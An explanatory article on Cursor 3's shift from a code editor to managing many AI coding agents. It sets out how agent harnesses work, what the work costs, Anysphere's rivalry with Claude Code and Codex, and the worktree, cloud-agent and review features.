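# Cursor 3 and its competition with Claude Code and OpenAI Codex

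## What are Cursor, Claude Code and Codex?

Cursor is a program for writing software with the help of AI. Its maker, the San Francisco company Anysphere, released Cursor 3 on 2 April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cursor refreshes its vibe coding platform with focus on AI agents* (2026). The new version added a window where developers can direct many AI agents at once. The analyst firm Constellation Research expected it to compete more directly with Claude Code and Codex, the agent products of two much larger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX has owned Anysphere since August 2026 and renamed the app Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), after nearly all of the competition between the three products had taken place.

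Developers use the three products in much the same way. They describe a change in ordinary language, and the software works through their files to make it.

### How a coding agent fixes a failing test

Programmers write tests: short programs that run a piece of code and check that the result is right. Suppose the tests for a website's login code have started to fail, and the developer types a request to fix them. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this kind of job as its teaching example. The work goes roughly as follows:

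1. The agent runs the tests and reads the error messages.
2. It searches the project for the code that handles logins and reads the relevant files.
3. It edits the file that contains the fault.
4. It runs the tests again, and returns to the code if any still fail.
5. Once they pass, it reports what it changed.

A coding agent combines a model and a harness. The model is the trained AI system, such as Claude or GPT, that produces text and code. It cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The harness is the conventional software around the model that gives it tools, determines what information it receives and runs its commands.

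They work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes in detail. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that it sends to the model. The developer's instruction is only a small part of it. In Codex, the prompt also lists the available tools, the agent's working folder, which files the agent may change and when it must ask for permission. The model replies with either a final message to the developer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command". If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model replies with a final message.

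Anthropic's more detailed walk-through of the login repair has four passes through this loop. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. On the second pass it reads the login file and its test file. On the third it edits the login file and reruns the tests, and on the fourth it writes its report. The model chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, rather than following a preprogrammed sequence. A larger job, such as reorganising the whole login system, can take dozens of tool calls.

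The harness also controls how much the agent may do unsupervised. Claude Code has a manual mode, in which it asks before every file edit and command, and an automatic mode, in which a second AI system screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a bad edit. These copies can't reverse changes outside the developer's files, such as changes to a remote database.

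How much a good harness adds is a live question, and it matters a great deal to Anysphere, which built its business on running other companies' models. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses, among them Claude Code and the terminal version of Codex. They found the same seven parts in nearly all of them:

- the loop itself
- the connection to the model
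- the tools
- memory
- safety controls
- the coordination of several agents
- ways for users to add features

The smallest harness in their study has about 100 lines of code and a single tool. Its developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models at different dates, but it suggests that a capable model needs little help to finish a well-defined repair, and that the rest of a commercial harness serves other purposes, such as safety, error recovery and cost control. Reports from Cursor 3 users give some support to the point about cost. InfoQ (2026) concluded that, if these reports are representative, the way a harness selects context and handles tool calls can noticeably change what a job costs.

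The interface is the layer around the harness that the developer sees. It may be a terminal, which is a plain window for typed commands, or an integrated development environment (IDE), which is a program for editing, running and debugging code. The loop underneath can be identical in both, as it is across the versions of Claude Code. Cursor 3 mainly changed the interface. *Meet the new Cursor* describes an interface that Anysphere built from scratch around agents, while keeping the IDE available for developers who want to work on the code themselves.

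### What the repair costs

Model makers measure text in tokens, units of about a short word. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually reaches it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The company pays the API price, which is several times higher per token the model writes (output) than per token sent to it (input). In February 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its newest model, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). For 2026 models, the technology site tbreak lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30, and SpaceX's Grok 4.6 at $2 and $6.

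Agents use tokens quickly because the harness resends the whole conversation on every pass. Some invented but plausible numbers for the login repair make this concrete. Let the first prompt hold 5,000 tokens, let each later prompt be 3,000 tokens longer than the one before, and let the model write 500 tokens per pass. Over four passes the model receives 5,000 + 8,000 + 11,000 + 14,000 = 38,000 tokens and writes 2,000. The bill is then:

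| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | $0.114 | $0.030 | $0.144 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | $0.190 | $0.060 | $0.250 |
| Grok 4.6 (2026) | $0.076 | $0.012 | $0.088 |

The last prompt contains only 14,000 tokens, so well over half of the input is text the model has received before. The repetition grows with each pass, so once the conversation is long, doubling the number of passes roughly quadruples the amount of text sent.

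Prompt caching removes much of this waste. The model's maker stores the computation for text it has already processed and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, which lowers the cost. Bolin lists changes that break this match in Codex, including switching models or changing the available tools in the middle of a conversation. Switching models partway through a job therefore adds to the cost. This is more of a concern for Cursor, which offers models from several companies, than for a product that runs one family of models.

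Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output combined. When a conversation approaches this limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Claude Code and Codex both do this automatically. The summary can drop instructions that the developer gave early on, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file, which the harness supplies again with every request.

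A repair costs only a few cents, which is trivial next to a programmer's wages. But the cost becomes significant when a developer runs several agents all day, as Cursor 3 encourages.

### Where the three products came from

Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, founded Anysphere in 2022. The company released Cursor the following year. Cursor began as a fork, or modified copy, of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used code editor, whose underlying code is open source. An extension, which is an add-on that runs inside the editor, can change only what VS Code allows. Truell and Asif explain that they chose a fork instead so they could shape the interface themselves. The fork also made switching easy for VS Code users, who already knew most of Cursor.

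Early versions of Cursor helped people who still wrote code by hand. Autocomplete proposed the next lines as the developer typed, and a chat panel answered questions about the project and rewrote passages on request. Anysphere later added an agent that could search a whole project, edit several files and run commands. By the time of Cursor 3, the product could do everything in the login example, but it was still built around the IDE.

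Anthropic announced Claude Code on 24 February 2025, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was at first a limited research preview, as Maginative's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reported, and it ran in the terminal, without an editor. A developer opened it in a project folder, typed a request and watched the agent's actions scroll past. Because it worked in the terminal, the agent could run any command that the developer could. Anthropic has since added a desktop app, a web version, extensions for IDEs and a connection to the workplace chat service Slack. Claude Code uses Anthropic's own models, and the company recommends Sonnet for most coding and Opus for harder decisions about a program's design.

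Within two months, OpenAI followed with Codex CLI (command-line interface), a terminal agent that Bolin says launched in April 2025. By January 2026, the name Codex also covered a cloud service that runs the agent on a remote machine and an extension for VS Code. OpenAI has since added a desktop app. They all use the same harness, and OpenAI publishes the source code of the terminal version. Codex CLI normally calls OpenAI's models, but users can connect it to any service that accepts requests in the same format.

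OpenAI first used the name Codex in 2021 for a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code. That model powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool. It completed code but, unlike the current Codex agent, could not work in a loop or run tests to check its suggestions. The name still causes some confusion because OpenAI also uses it for newer models such as GPT-5.2-Codex. In comparisons with Cursor and Claude Code, "Codex" means the agent.

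### A customer of its own rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI each make both the model and the harness for their agents. Anysphere made its own harness and interface, but for most of its history it bought the most capable models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Early in Anysphere's history, in 2023, OpenAI's Startup Fund led an $8 million investment in the company.

The arrangement suited everyone while the model makers sold models and Anysphere sold an editor. It became awkward when Anthropic announced Claude Code, a competitor to Cursor, at the same launch as a new model that Cursor endorsed. According to Maginative, Cursor called Claude "best-in-class for real-world coding tasks".

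When a developer runs the login repair in Cursor with Claude as the model, Anthropic collects the API price, and Anysphere has to recover that amount from the customer or absorb it. Anthropic therefore sets one of its competitor's largest costs. By the summer of 2025, Anysphere had changed its billing to pass token costs beyond a $20 allowance on to users (Willison, 2025). When the same developer runs the repair in Claude Code, Anthropic pays only for its own computing and can charge whatever it likes for the result.

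Anthropic and OpenAI also control whether Cursor gets their models at all. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI set 12 November 2026 as the date for ending Cursor's access to its models. It then extended the deadline without announcing a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The article lists Anthropic's and Google's models as still available in the renamed product's terminal tool.

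Anthropic and OpenAI also depended on Cursor to some extent, since they earned revenue when its users chose Claude or GPT. Cursor could offer both, along with Google's models, in one place. Anysphere had also begun to train its own models, called Composer, and promoted the second version alongside Cursor 3 as a fast choice with generous usage limits. But many of its customers had come for Claude and GPT, and by April 2026 they could get either one, with an agent, directly from its maker.

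## Why did Anysphere turn from a code editor to managing agents?

Anysphere said publicly that agents had become good enough to write most of the code, so developers needed a place to direct agents more than a place to write code themselves. The company also had a commercial reason to change, because some of its users were leaving for Claude Code and Codex, and Claude Code's revenue overtook Cursor's in early 2026. Anysphere had offered agents since 2024, before either competitor existed in its current form, but it seems to have decided to make the editor secondary only in the winter of 2025–26.

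### Truell's "third era"

Michael Truell, Anysphere's chief executive, gave the company's reasoning in a February 2026 essay, *The third era of AI software development*. gu-log's *Cursor's CEO Says It Out Loud* (2026), a blog post that quotes the essay at length, lists the three eras as follows:

1. Autocomplete, which Cursor calls Tab. It works best on repetitive passages. Truell thought this era lasted nearly two years.
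2. Synchronous agents. These usually work on the developer's own computer, with the developer watching.
3. Cloud agents. Each agent works on its own rented remote machine, sometimes for hours, and returns with logs, a video or a working preview of the result.

Truell wrote that in the era of cloud agents, developers divide up problems, review results, give feedback and run several agents at once. He compared this to building a factory that makes the software. He thought the era of synchronous agents might last less than a year, and that cloud agents would do the vast majority of development work within a year.

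Truell supported the argument with figures from Cursor. In March 2025, Cursor had 2.5 autocomplete users for every agent user. By February 2026, it had two agent users for every autocomplete user, and agent use had grown fifteenfold.

This is a large shift, but developers didn't necessarily give up autocomplete. Anysphere's president, Oskar Schulz, said in March that 95% of Cursor users were agent users, according to Garfinkle's Fortune feature *Cursor's crossroads* (2026). If Schulz and Truell counted users the same way, nearly half of all Cursor users still used autocomplete, and at least about nine in ten of those also used agents. Most people had added agents to the way they already worked, which is a reason to keep the IDE, as Cursor 3 did.

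Truell also wrote that cloud agents created 35% of the pull requests merged inside Anysphere. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that others review before it joins the main code. This figure is weaker evidence about Cursor's customers, because Anysphere's engineers build the agents, use them before anyone else and know how to set up a project for them. The figure also counts a one-word correction the same as a new feature.

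Truell conceded in the essay that most companies weren't ready. Many software projects have a test that sometimes fails for no good reason, and human programmers learn to ignore it. He wrote that when many agents are at work, the same test interrupts every run.

### Why agents that test their work needed a different interface

Jonas Nelle, one of Cursor's heads of engineering, gave a more practical account in *Cursor's Third Era*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. Anysphere had offered cloud agents since June 2025, but the remote machines they ran on typically lacked the software needed to run the customer's project. An agent could read and change the code but couldn't run it to check that the changes worked. Anysphere's staff used these agents mainly for small edits to text.

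The version that Anysphere released on 24 February 2026 could run and test the program. In one demonstration, Nelle asked for a better error message when someone tries to save a password or other secret that is too long, but gave no instructions for testing it. The agent used the browser's developer tools to fill the field with 5,000 copies of the letter A, pressed save and sent back a picture of the new message. Another agent worked for half an hour, partly because it tested its changes from start to finish.

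Nelle expected a typical task, which had taken 30 seconds to three minutes, to take anywhere from three minutes to three hours. Developers don't want to watch an agent for that long, so they start other tasks, and the hard part becomes remembering what each agent is doing and checking what it produced. Nelle said that review had become one of the new bottlenecks, and that a short video was an easier way to start understanding a change than a huge list of edited lines. His colleague Samantha Whitmore still often wanted to read the code after watching the video.

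Cursor's existing interface suited this badly because an editor built around open files has no obvious place to show several unfinished jobs. In their launch post for Cursor 3, Truell and Asif complained that engineers were still micromanaging individual agents, following separate conversations and jumping between terminals and windows.

Truell and Nelle both linked the timing of the change to particular models. In his essay, Truell credited Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anysphere's own Composer 1.5 with the recent acceleration. Nelle also named Opus 4.5, and said the Anthropic and OpenAI models had sharply increased how long an agent could work alone. The progress that made Cursor's new direction possible therefore came largely from its competitors.

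### The meeting of 5 January

The same progress caused alarm inside Anysphere. Employees tried Opus 4.5 over the end-of-year holiday and found they no longer needed to check every line it wrote, according to Forbes's *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026). Truell had described Cursor to the magazine in 2024 as a kind of "Google Docs for programmers", in which people and AI refined code together. A developer who could have AI build a whole feature had much less use for such an editor.

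Staff returned on 5 January 2026 to an all-hands meeting with a slide deck titled "War Time". Leaders warned that they might scrap projects and change priorities. According to employees' accounts in *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, a Business Insider profile by Goel and Rollet (2026), Truell told staff at the meeting that the company would cancel unnecessary meetings and might move people to other teams that week. Afterwards, Anysphere began a long comparison of its prices with those of Claude Code and Codex, and met its largest customers to reassure them.

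The top priority at that meeting was to build the best coding model. Neither account mentions Truell announcing a new interface. Executives wanted their own model so that they would rely less on Anthropic and OpenAI and have more control over prices, and a new interface would not have achieved either goal. Cursor 3 was therefore only part of Anysphere's response to Claude Code, and perhaps not the part its leaders thought most urgent.

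Anysphere had known about Claude Code for about a year. In early 2025 Anthropic called Anysphere, then its largest customer, to show it the tool before the launch. Forbes reports that Claude Code didn't at first look like a direct competitor to the editor. A person familiar with the discussions told Goel and Rollet that Anthropic's executives had privately described it as more of a research effort than a major commercial push.

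### Revenue in early 2026

Companies like Anysphere usually report a run rate, which is current revenue projected over a year. A run rate of $2 billion means about $167 million in revenue in the latest month. Cursor's run rate was roughly $100 million at the start of 2025, reached $500 million in May and passed $1 billion in October or November, depending on the report.

In February 2026 it passed $2 billion, double the figure of three months earlier. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg reported this from a person familiar with the matter, who also said that corporate customers accounted for about 60% of the revenue. Two investors gave Garfinkle the same total. Anthropic said that month, when it announced a $30 billion funding round, that Claude Code's run rate was over $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year. ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help 'fuel' frontier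 AI research* quotes the announcement.

| | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate around the new year | between $1 billion and $2 billion | at most about $1.25 billion |
| Run rate in February 2026 | over $2 billion | over $2.5 billion |
| Origin of the February figure | anonymous sources and investors | Anthropic's announcement |

The new-year row is inferred from the growth each source described. It suggests that the two products were close in size at the time of the "War Time" meeting, and that Cursor may still have been larger. Truell declared the emergency because of what he expected to happen, and Claude Code overtook Cursor within weeks.

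The February totals also understate Anthropic's position, since some of Cursor's revenue went to Anthropic as payment for Claude.

Anysphere did not appear to be in decline. Techzine's *Annual revenue of AI coding assistant Cursor reaches $2 billion* notes that the Bloomberg report followed a week of social media posts about developers leaving for Claude Code, and suggests that the timing was no coincidence. But Ramp and Brex, which issue company credit cards and can see what businesses spend, also told Forbes that Cursor's revenue kept growing through February. Ramp added that, among businesses that buy AI products, the proportion using Cursor was slipping slightly.

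Revenue can be slow to reflect that kind of loss, because a company on a long contract keeps paying after some of its engineers have moved to another tool. Anysphere had been pursuing these contracts partly because they are more stable, but they made up only 13.6% of its run rate in November 2025, according to documents that Forbes saw. Growth through February doesn't show whether customers were about to leave.

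### What developers and Cursor's engineers told reporters

The most visible departure was Valon, a startup that services mortgages. More than 90 of its employees cancelled their Cursor subscriptions in February because they no longer needed the editor. They moved to Claude Code and used it to fix bugs and transfer data between systems. Posts about the decision helped start a "Cursor is dead" story online.

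*Cursor Launches a New AI Agent Experience to Take On Claude Code* (Zeff, 2026), published in WIRED, reports that other developers had a different reason for leaving. Several said they had moved most of their AI coding to Claude Code and Codex, in large part because Anthropic and OpenAI sold subscriptions that allowed far more use than the price would normally buy. Ronald Mannak, founder of the startup Pico AI, said he largely used whichever tool had the most generous usage limit. Jack Crawford, a cofounder of the startup mVara, had used Cursor heavily the year before but now rarely opened it, and he also cited the value of the Claude Code subscription.

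These reasons call for different remedies. Cursor 3 could plausibly win back a team like Valon's, which wanted agents and didn't need an editor. It offered much less to Mannak or Crawford, who would still have paid more for the same kind of agent in a new window.

Garfinkle's interviews suggest that developers didn't usually leave Cursor entirely. She spoke to six developers and founders, and all of them used some combination of Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and other tools. Speak, which makes a language-learning app, falls between these developers and those who left. Its 50 engineers all used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, and kept Cursor for reviewing changes, but its cofounder Andrew Hsu told Forbes that Cursor's role was shrinking. All these accounts come from a few dozen people at most, many of them startup founders, who tend to change tools early, so they can show why some developers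 left but not how many did.

Cursor's engineering heads agreed that the market had moved. Nelle told Zeff that the profession had "completely changed" in a few months, and that much of the product behind Cursor's success was "not as important going forward anymore". He expected developers to spend their days talking to different agents and checking their work. He and Alexi Robbins, his fellow head of engineering on Cursor 3, argued that it didn't matter which interface people chose, as long as they used Cursor. This made sense for a company with a popular editor and an untested replacement. Zeff doubted that Anysphere could keep up in agents unless it soon raised much more money.

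### The claim that Claude Code held 54% of the market

In December 2025, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic had 54% of the AI coding market and OpenAI 21%. Articles about this competition often give the 54% as Claude Code's share.

Those shares are for companies that make models. Anthropic's share covers businesses' use of its models for coding in general, including through Claude Code. A company that ran Claude inside Cursor was also using Anthropic's models, so Cursor's success could raise Anthropic's share. The figure therefore can't show that Claude Code was ahead of Cursor.

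Menlo based its estimates on its own model of the market and a survey of about 500 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. It is also a major investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove bias, and the revenue figures also point to strong demand for Claude. The 54% estimate also doesn't measure Claude Code's market share, so the run rates are a better guide to how the two products compared.

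### How old was the plan?

Anysphere reached Cursor 3 through a series of releases, most of which moved work away from the editor:

| Date | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Agent features in the editor | An agent that carries out a task in several steps |
| June 2025 | Cloud agents | Agents on remote machines |
| 29 October 2025 | Cursor 2.0 | An interface for parallel agents, and the first Composer model |
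| 24 February 2026 | New cloud agents | Agents that test their changes and record the result |
| Early 2026 | Automations | Agents that start without a person's request |
| 19 March 2026 | Glass, an early alpha | A separate interface built around agents |
| 2 April 2026 | Cursor 3 | The finished version of Glass, inside the desktop app |

Cursor 2.0 was the clearest forerunner. Willison's *Composer* (2025), a blog post from the day of its release, describes a refreshed interface focused on agents and on running them in parallel. The Decoder reported that up to eight agents could work on a single prompt, each in an isolated copy of the code so that they didn't overwrite one another's files. Automations then let agents start work without a new prompt. Sacra's *Cursor's Shift to Autonomous Agents* explains that a timer, a Slack thread or newly uploaded code can start an agent, which edits files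 and runs tests in the background.

Cursor 3 first appeared under the code name Glass, alongside the Composer 2 model, according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor Glass Is What Happens When an IDE Stops Pretending*. In *What is Cursor Glass?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, some early users complained that the company had provided no screenshots or list of changes and that they could hardly work out how to open it. One thought it looked like Codex. Another had read that Anysphere's leaders no longer cared about making an editor for people who write code alongside AI. The full release followed two weeks after Glass appeared.

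Anysphere was interested in agents before the crisis of January 2026. In 2024 it wrote that it wanted to build a tool that would eventually write all of the world's software. When Cursor reached a $100 million run rate, around the beginning of 2025, Asplund wrote in *Cursor at $100M ARR* that it had already gone from autocomplete to something close to a full agent. The cloud agents of June 2025 and the parallel agents of October came after Claude Code's launch, so competition may have influenced them, but Cursor's revenue was still multiplying at the time. Anysphere had probably started even the self-testing cloud agents before the January meeting, since Nelle and Robbins wrote in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that it had been developing them internally for "the last few months".

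The editor's role changed over the winter. In remarks that Fortune (2025) published on 25 December, Truell still presented Cursor as a tool that let experts either work on the details of their code or hand a whole task to the AI. Four weeks later, Cursor's head of developer education, Lee Robinson, said at an event the company sponsored that "The IDE is kind of dead", as quoted in Every's *What the Team Behind Cursor Knows About the Future of Code* (2026). By March, Schulz was telling Garfinkle that the IDE was no longer the right form when developers could produce ten times more code.

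Anysphere says it turned to managing agents because models had improved, while according to reports from inside the company, it was responding to Claude Code. These explanations can both be true. Opus 4.5 showed Anysphere's engineers that they could work without an editor, and Anthropic was already selling the model to Anysphere's customers through Claude Code, which didn't have one.

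## How does Cursor 3 run and supervise several agents?

Cursor 3 lists all of a developer's agents in one window, can give each a separate copy of the code, and gathers their results for review. The developer must still set the tasks, resolve conflicts between the agents' changes, and decide what to merge. At launch, Cursor 3 handled cloud agents better than several agents on one computer, because Anysphere had just replaced a reliable way of separating local agents with one that depended on the model to follow instructions.

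### Starting agents and keeping track of them

The Agents Window opens alongside the editor, and developers can use both at once. The editor shows a project's files, while the Agents Window shows conversations with agents, which can cover several repositories at a time. A repository is a project's code and the record of its past changes.

A developer can start an agent by typing a request in the window, or from a web page, a phone, Slack, GitHub (where many companies store code and review pull requests) or Linear (a tool for tracking bugs and planned work). Mentioning Cursor in a Slack message is enough to start one, according to *Cursor 3 Is Not an IDE Update*, a blog walk-through of the release. Agents started from these other services run in the cloud but appear in the same sidebar as those on the developer's computer.

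The Decoder's *New Cursor 3 ditches the classic IDE layout for an "agent-first" interface* describes a company screenshot showing dozens of agents in that sidebar. The selected agent had spent ten hours looking for the cause of unreliable tests, and its page held videos, a summary and test results.

Anysphere later released an iPhone app that sends a notification when an agent finishes, needs input or is ready for review. The Cursor changelog also describes Remote Control, which lets a developer use the phone to direct an agent running on a home or office computer, as long as the computer stays awake.

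### Where an agent runs

An agent can work in one of four places:

| Place | What the agent edits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Local folder | The developer's own working files | A second agent there would edit the same files |
| Worktree | A second copy of the files on the same computer | It needs its own setup and shares the computer's memory and processor |
| Cloud machine | A fresh copy on a rented remote machine | The machine needs everything the project depends on |
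| Remote server | Files on another computer, reached over SSH | The developer has to have and maintain the server |

SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer over a network. It suits projects that already live on a company server.

Nelle and Robbins argued for running agents on cloud machines in a talk at an Anthropic event in May. The abstract, in Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), says local agents compete for the computer's resources and limit a developer to one or two tasks at a time. A cloud agent copies the repository from GitHub or a similar service, works on a separate branch (a line of changes kept apart from the main version) and can open a pull request when it finishes.

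In a later release, Anysphere added an agent that helps install what a project needs on the cloud machine, which the company says takes under ten minutes. Cursor then saves a snapshot of the machine so that later agents can start from it.

### How worktrees keep edits apart

Git, which most developers use to record changes to code, normally gives them one working copy of a repository. A worktree is an additional working copy in another folder, connected to the same history. If two agents in separate worktrees edit the login page, each changes its own copy of the file, and the edits don't appear in the other agent's copy.

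A new worktree contains only the files that Git records. It usually lacks installed libraries and the file of passwords and settings that developers keep out of Git, so the program often won't run there. A project can list setup commands for Cursor to run in each new worktree. One example in Cursor's *Worktrees* documentation installs the libraries, copies the settings file and updates the database. Cursor can delete old worktrees to save disk space, and by default it keeps about 20.

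Worktrees only postpone a conflict between two agents that change the same lines. Suppose a line of code keeps users logged in for 30 minutes. One agent changes it to 60 and another to 15. The first branch merges normally. When the developer tries to merge the second, Git stops because both branches have changed that line since they split. Someone has to choose a number, and neither agent has the information to tell which one the company wants.

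Git compares only text, so it misses some conflicts. One agent might rename a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file. Git would merge both changes without a warning, and the program would break. Running the tests after each merge may catch this, and giving simultaneous agents work in different parts of the code also helps.

### The worktree problems at launch

In Cursor 2, developers used buttons to start an agent in a worktree, a separate copy of the code, and to apply its changes to their main copy. Cursor 3 replaced these buttons in the editor with typed commands such as `/worktree`. After that command, the agent followed written instructions to create and manage the worktree itself.

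This made the separation less reliable. A bug report titled *Worktree application not consistent* describes an agent that began in a worktree and then sometimes edited the main copy when the user made a second request. On the Cursor forum, one user reported more than 20 attempts with no successful worktree session and went back to Cursor 2. Others complained that the agent used tokens on setup and kept interrupting them to ask for permission.

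Unhappy users are more likely to post on a forum, so these complaints can't show how common the failures were. But Anysphere's staff confirmed some of the gaps, including that the commands didn't work in Plan Mode, where an agent proposes a plan before it edits anything. *Recreate Parallel Coding with Markdown Skills and Sub-Agents*, a summary of a talk about the change, gives as a reason that Anysphere could delete about 15,000 lines of code that supported a feature for a small group of advanced users. The new commands could also work across several repositories at once, which one customer had been waiting for.

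Anysphere later built worktrees into the Agents Window, where Cursor creates the copy itself. Cursor's *Worktrees in Agents Window* announcement says one click will bring an agent's branch into the developer's main folder for testing. This restored much of the old convenience. But in *No "/apply-worktree" in new Agent Window*, a user who combined several branches in one folder objected that the button switched the active branch, and wrote a custom script to get around it.

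### Moving an agent between a computer and the cloud

A developer can start an agent on a laptop, move it to the cloud and later bring it back. The conversation and changed files move with it. As in the login repair, the harness sends the conversation to the model again on every pass, so after a move the model still has the original request, earlier test results and any corrections the developer made. A new agent with only the code would have to rediscover much of this.

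Developers usually move a job to the cloud to keep it running after they close the laptop, though they might also want to free the laptop for something else. Moving the job back to the laptop is useful for editing by hand, or for testing with a device or database available only locally. Software installed on the laptop isn't copied to the cloud machine, so moving a job there works best once the team has set up a cloud environment for the project.

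The handoff feature had gaps after launch. In *Can we move from cloud agent to local?*, a staff member explained that developers saw the option to bring an agent back to their computer only if they already had a local agent open for the same repository. A June bug report, *Cloud-origin agents have no "Move to → Machine" option in Agents Window*, describes an agent started from Linear that couldn't be moved to the user's computer. The user could download its branch and start a new local agent, but lost the conversation. Anysphere called the handoff very fast, but InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* notes that the company published no timings.

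By late June, a developer could also keep the main conversation on their laptop and send a single task to the cloud. The `/in-cloud` command gives the task to a subagent, a helper agent with its own cloud machine and branch, according to a copy of Cursor's documentation kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

### Trying several models on one task

The editor's `/best-of-n` command gives the same request to several models. Anysphere's example asks Claude Sonnet, GPT and Composer to fix a logout test that fails intermittently:

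1. Cursor creates a worktree for each model.
2. The three agents work at the same time without seeing one another's changes.
3. A parent agent comments on the differences between their results.
4. The developer picks one, or asks the parent agent to combine parts of several.

The command doesn't merge anything into the main copy automatically. It seems most useful when a task has several acceptable answers, such as a page layout, and one forum user valued the earlier version for that. For a bug with a clear test, the developer could try one model first and pay for another only if the first fails. The three login repairs priced earlier would cost about 48 cents together, compared with 9 to 25 cents for one, not counting the parent agent's tokens.

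The parent agent's commentary also comes from a model, so it can be wrong in the same way as the code. Running the tests on each version and reading the differences is a better way to choose.

### Checking the result

A cloud agent can try out its own change, as in the demonstration with the over-long password. It has a full desktop with a mouse and keyboard for this, according to Cursor's *Capabilities* page. In its *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* announcement, Anysphere suggests looking at the agent's videos, screenshots and logs before reading the code. A developer with doubts can take control of the agent's desktop and try the program there.

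A video helps a developer quickly spot when an agent has misunderstood the request, but it shows only what the agent chose to try. A payment form might work on video and still charge a customer twice after a lost connection, so the developer has to think about the cases the agent left out.

Design Mode helps developers correct a page's appearance. To show the agent which element to change, the developer opens the page in Cursor's built-in browser, clicks the element or drags a box around an area, and adds it to the conversation with an instruction such as "make this wider". According to Cursor's *3.1 · Changelog*, the next release let developers use the keyboard to move between nested elements, for example from a button to the panel that contains it.

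Once the result looks right, the Agents Window takes the change through the usual steps of code review:

1. The developer reads the diff, a list of the lines that the agent removed and added, and can edit it directly.
2. The developer stages the changes, which means choosing the ones to keep, and commits them to the branch.
3. Cursor uploads the branch and opens a pull request.
4. Automated tests run, and colleagues or review agents comment.
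5. Someone with permission merges the branch into the main version.

Anysphere has automated part of the fourth step with Bugbot, an agent that reviews pull requests. Anysphere says a later version took about 90 seconds per review instead of five minutes and found 0.62 bugs on average, up from 0.56. Developers can also ask a cloud agent to "babysit" a pull request, meaning it keeps working on the branch until the branch is ready to merge.

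### An example with two repositories and three tasks

Suppose an online shop keeps its website in one repository and its payment service in another. A developer uses the Agents Window to give out three tasks:

- Task A, on the website: accept discount codes typed in lower case.
- Task B, on the website: redesign the discount box for phones.
- Task C, on the payment service: replace an outdated library that 40 files use.

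Tasks A and B affect the same page, so each gets a worktree. Task C is the only job in its repository and can start in the ordinary local folder.

| Stage | What the agents do | Where the developer's attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the code and begin work | Writing clear requests and choosing where each agent runs |
| After 20 minutes | A finishes with a six-line change and a new test | Reading the diff, trying a few codes and opening a pull request |
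| After 40 minutes | B finishes with a tidy new layout | Noticing that the warning about expired codes has gone, and rejecting the result |
| End of the day | C has changed 15 files and moves to the cloud | Starting the move before closing the laptop |
| Evening | C finishes and its tests pass | None, apart from a notification |
| Next morning | C corrects its work and runs the tests again | Finding that refunds now round differently, and asking for a correction |
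| Merge | A and C go into their main versions | Checking that a discounted order still goes through both systems |

To reject B, the developer deletes its worktree, which doesn't affect the main copy or task A. This wastes little beyond the tokens and the time spent reading B. If the developer had accepted both website tasks, merging the second might have caused a conflict in the discount box.

No test covered the rounding error in task C, and the developer found it only because they knew how refunds should work. A fourth or fifth agent would give the developer more to read, and whether the extra output is worth that effort depends partly on how much of it passes review.

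### "Letting the developer drive"

Many developers disliked the new emphasis. *Cursor 3 Is Not an IDE Update* reports that about half an hour after the announcement, the top comment on the technology forum Hacker News was a request for Anysphere to keep its old philosophy of "letting the developer drive and the agent assist". The commenter used AI to write code but still spent most of the time reading and thinking about the code, and found extracts in a chat window unhelpful for that. InfoQ quotes another developer who found it practically impossible to concentrate while constantly switching between agents.

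A Cursor engineer replied within minutes that the IDE was still there. The Agents Window was separate, and people could use both or ignore the new window. Truell and Asif had also kept some of the editor's tools in the new window, including those for opening a file and jumping to a function's definition.

The reply was accurate, but the editor lost features in the same release. According to Cursor's *3.0 · Changelog*, Anysphere removed cloud agents from the editor and retired the old worktree controls. Developers who kept using the editor therefore had to open the Agents Window or a web page to start a cloud agent.

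Users on the Cursor forum complained that the new window lacked VS Code extensions, colour themes and automatic code formatting. One expected to fail the company's automated checks as a result. Another liked the update despite the general mood, and the otherwise hostile *Agents Window is NOT GOOD* says the window avoided the editor's severe slowdowns.

The objection also concerns how well developers can supervise agents. In the shop example, the developer could spot the rounding error because they already knew the payment service. Someone who stops reading code closely may gradually lose the knowledge needed to judge an agent's changes. The IDE is still available for close reading, but a busy developer may not have time for it.

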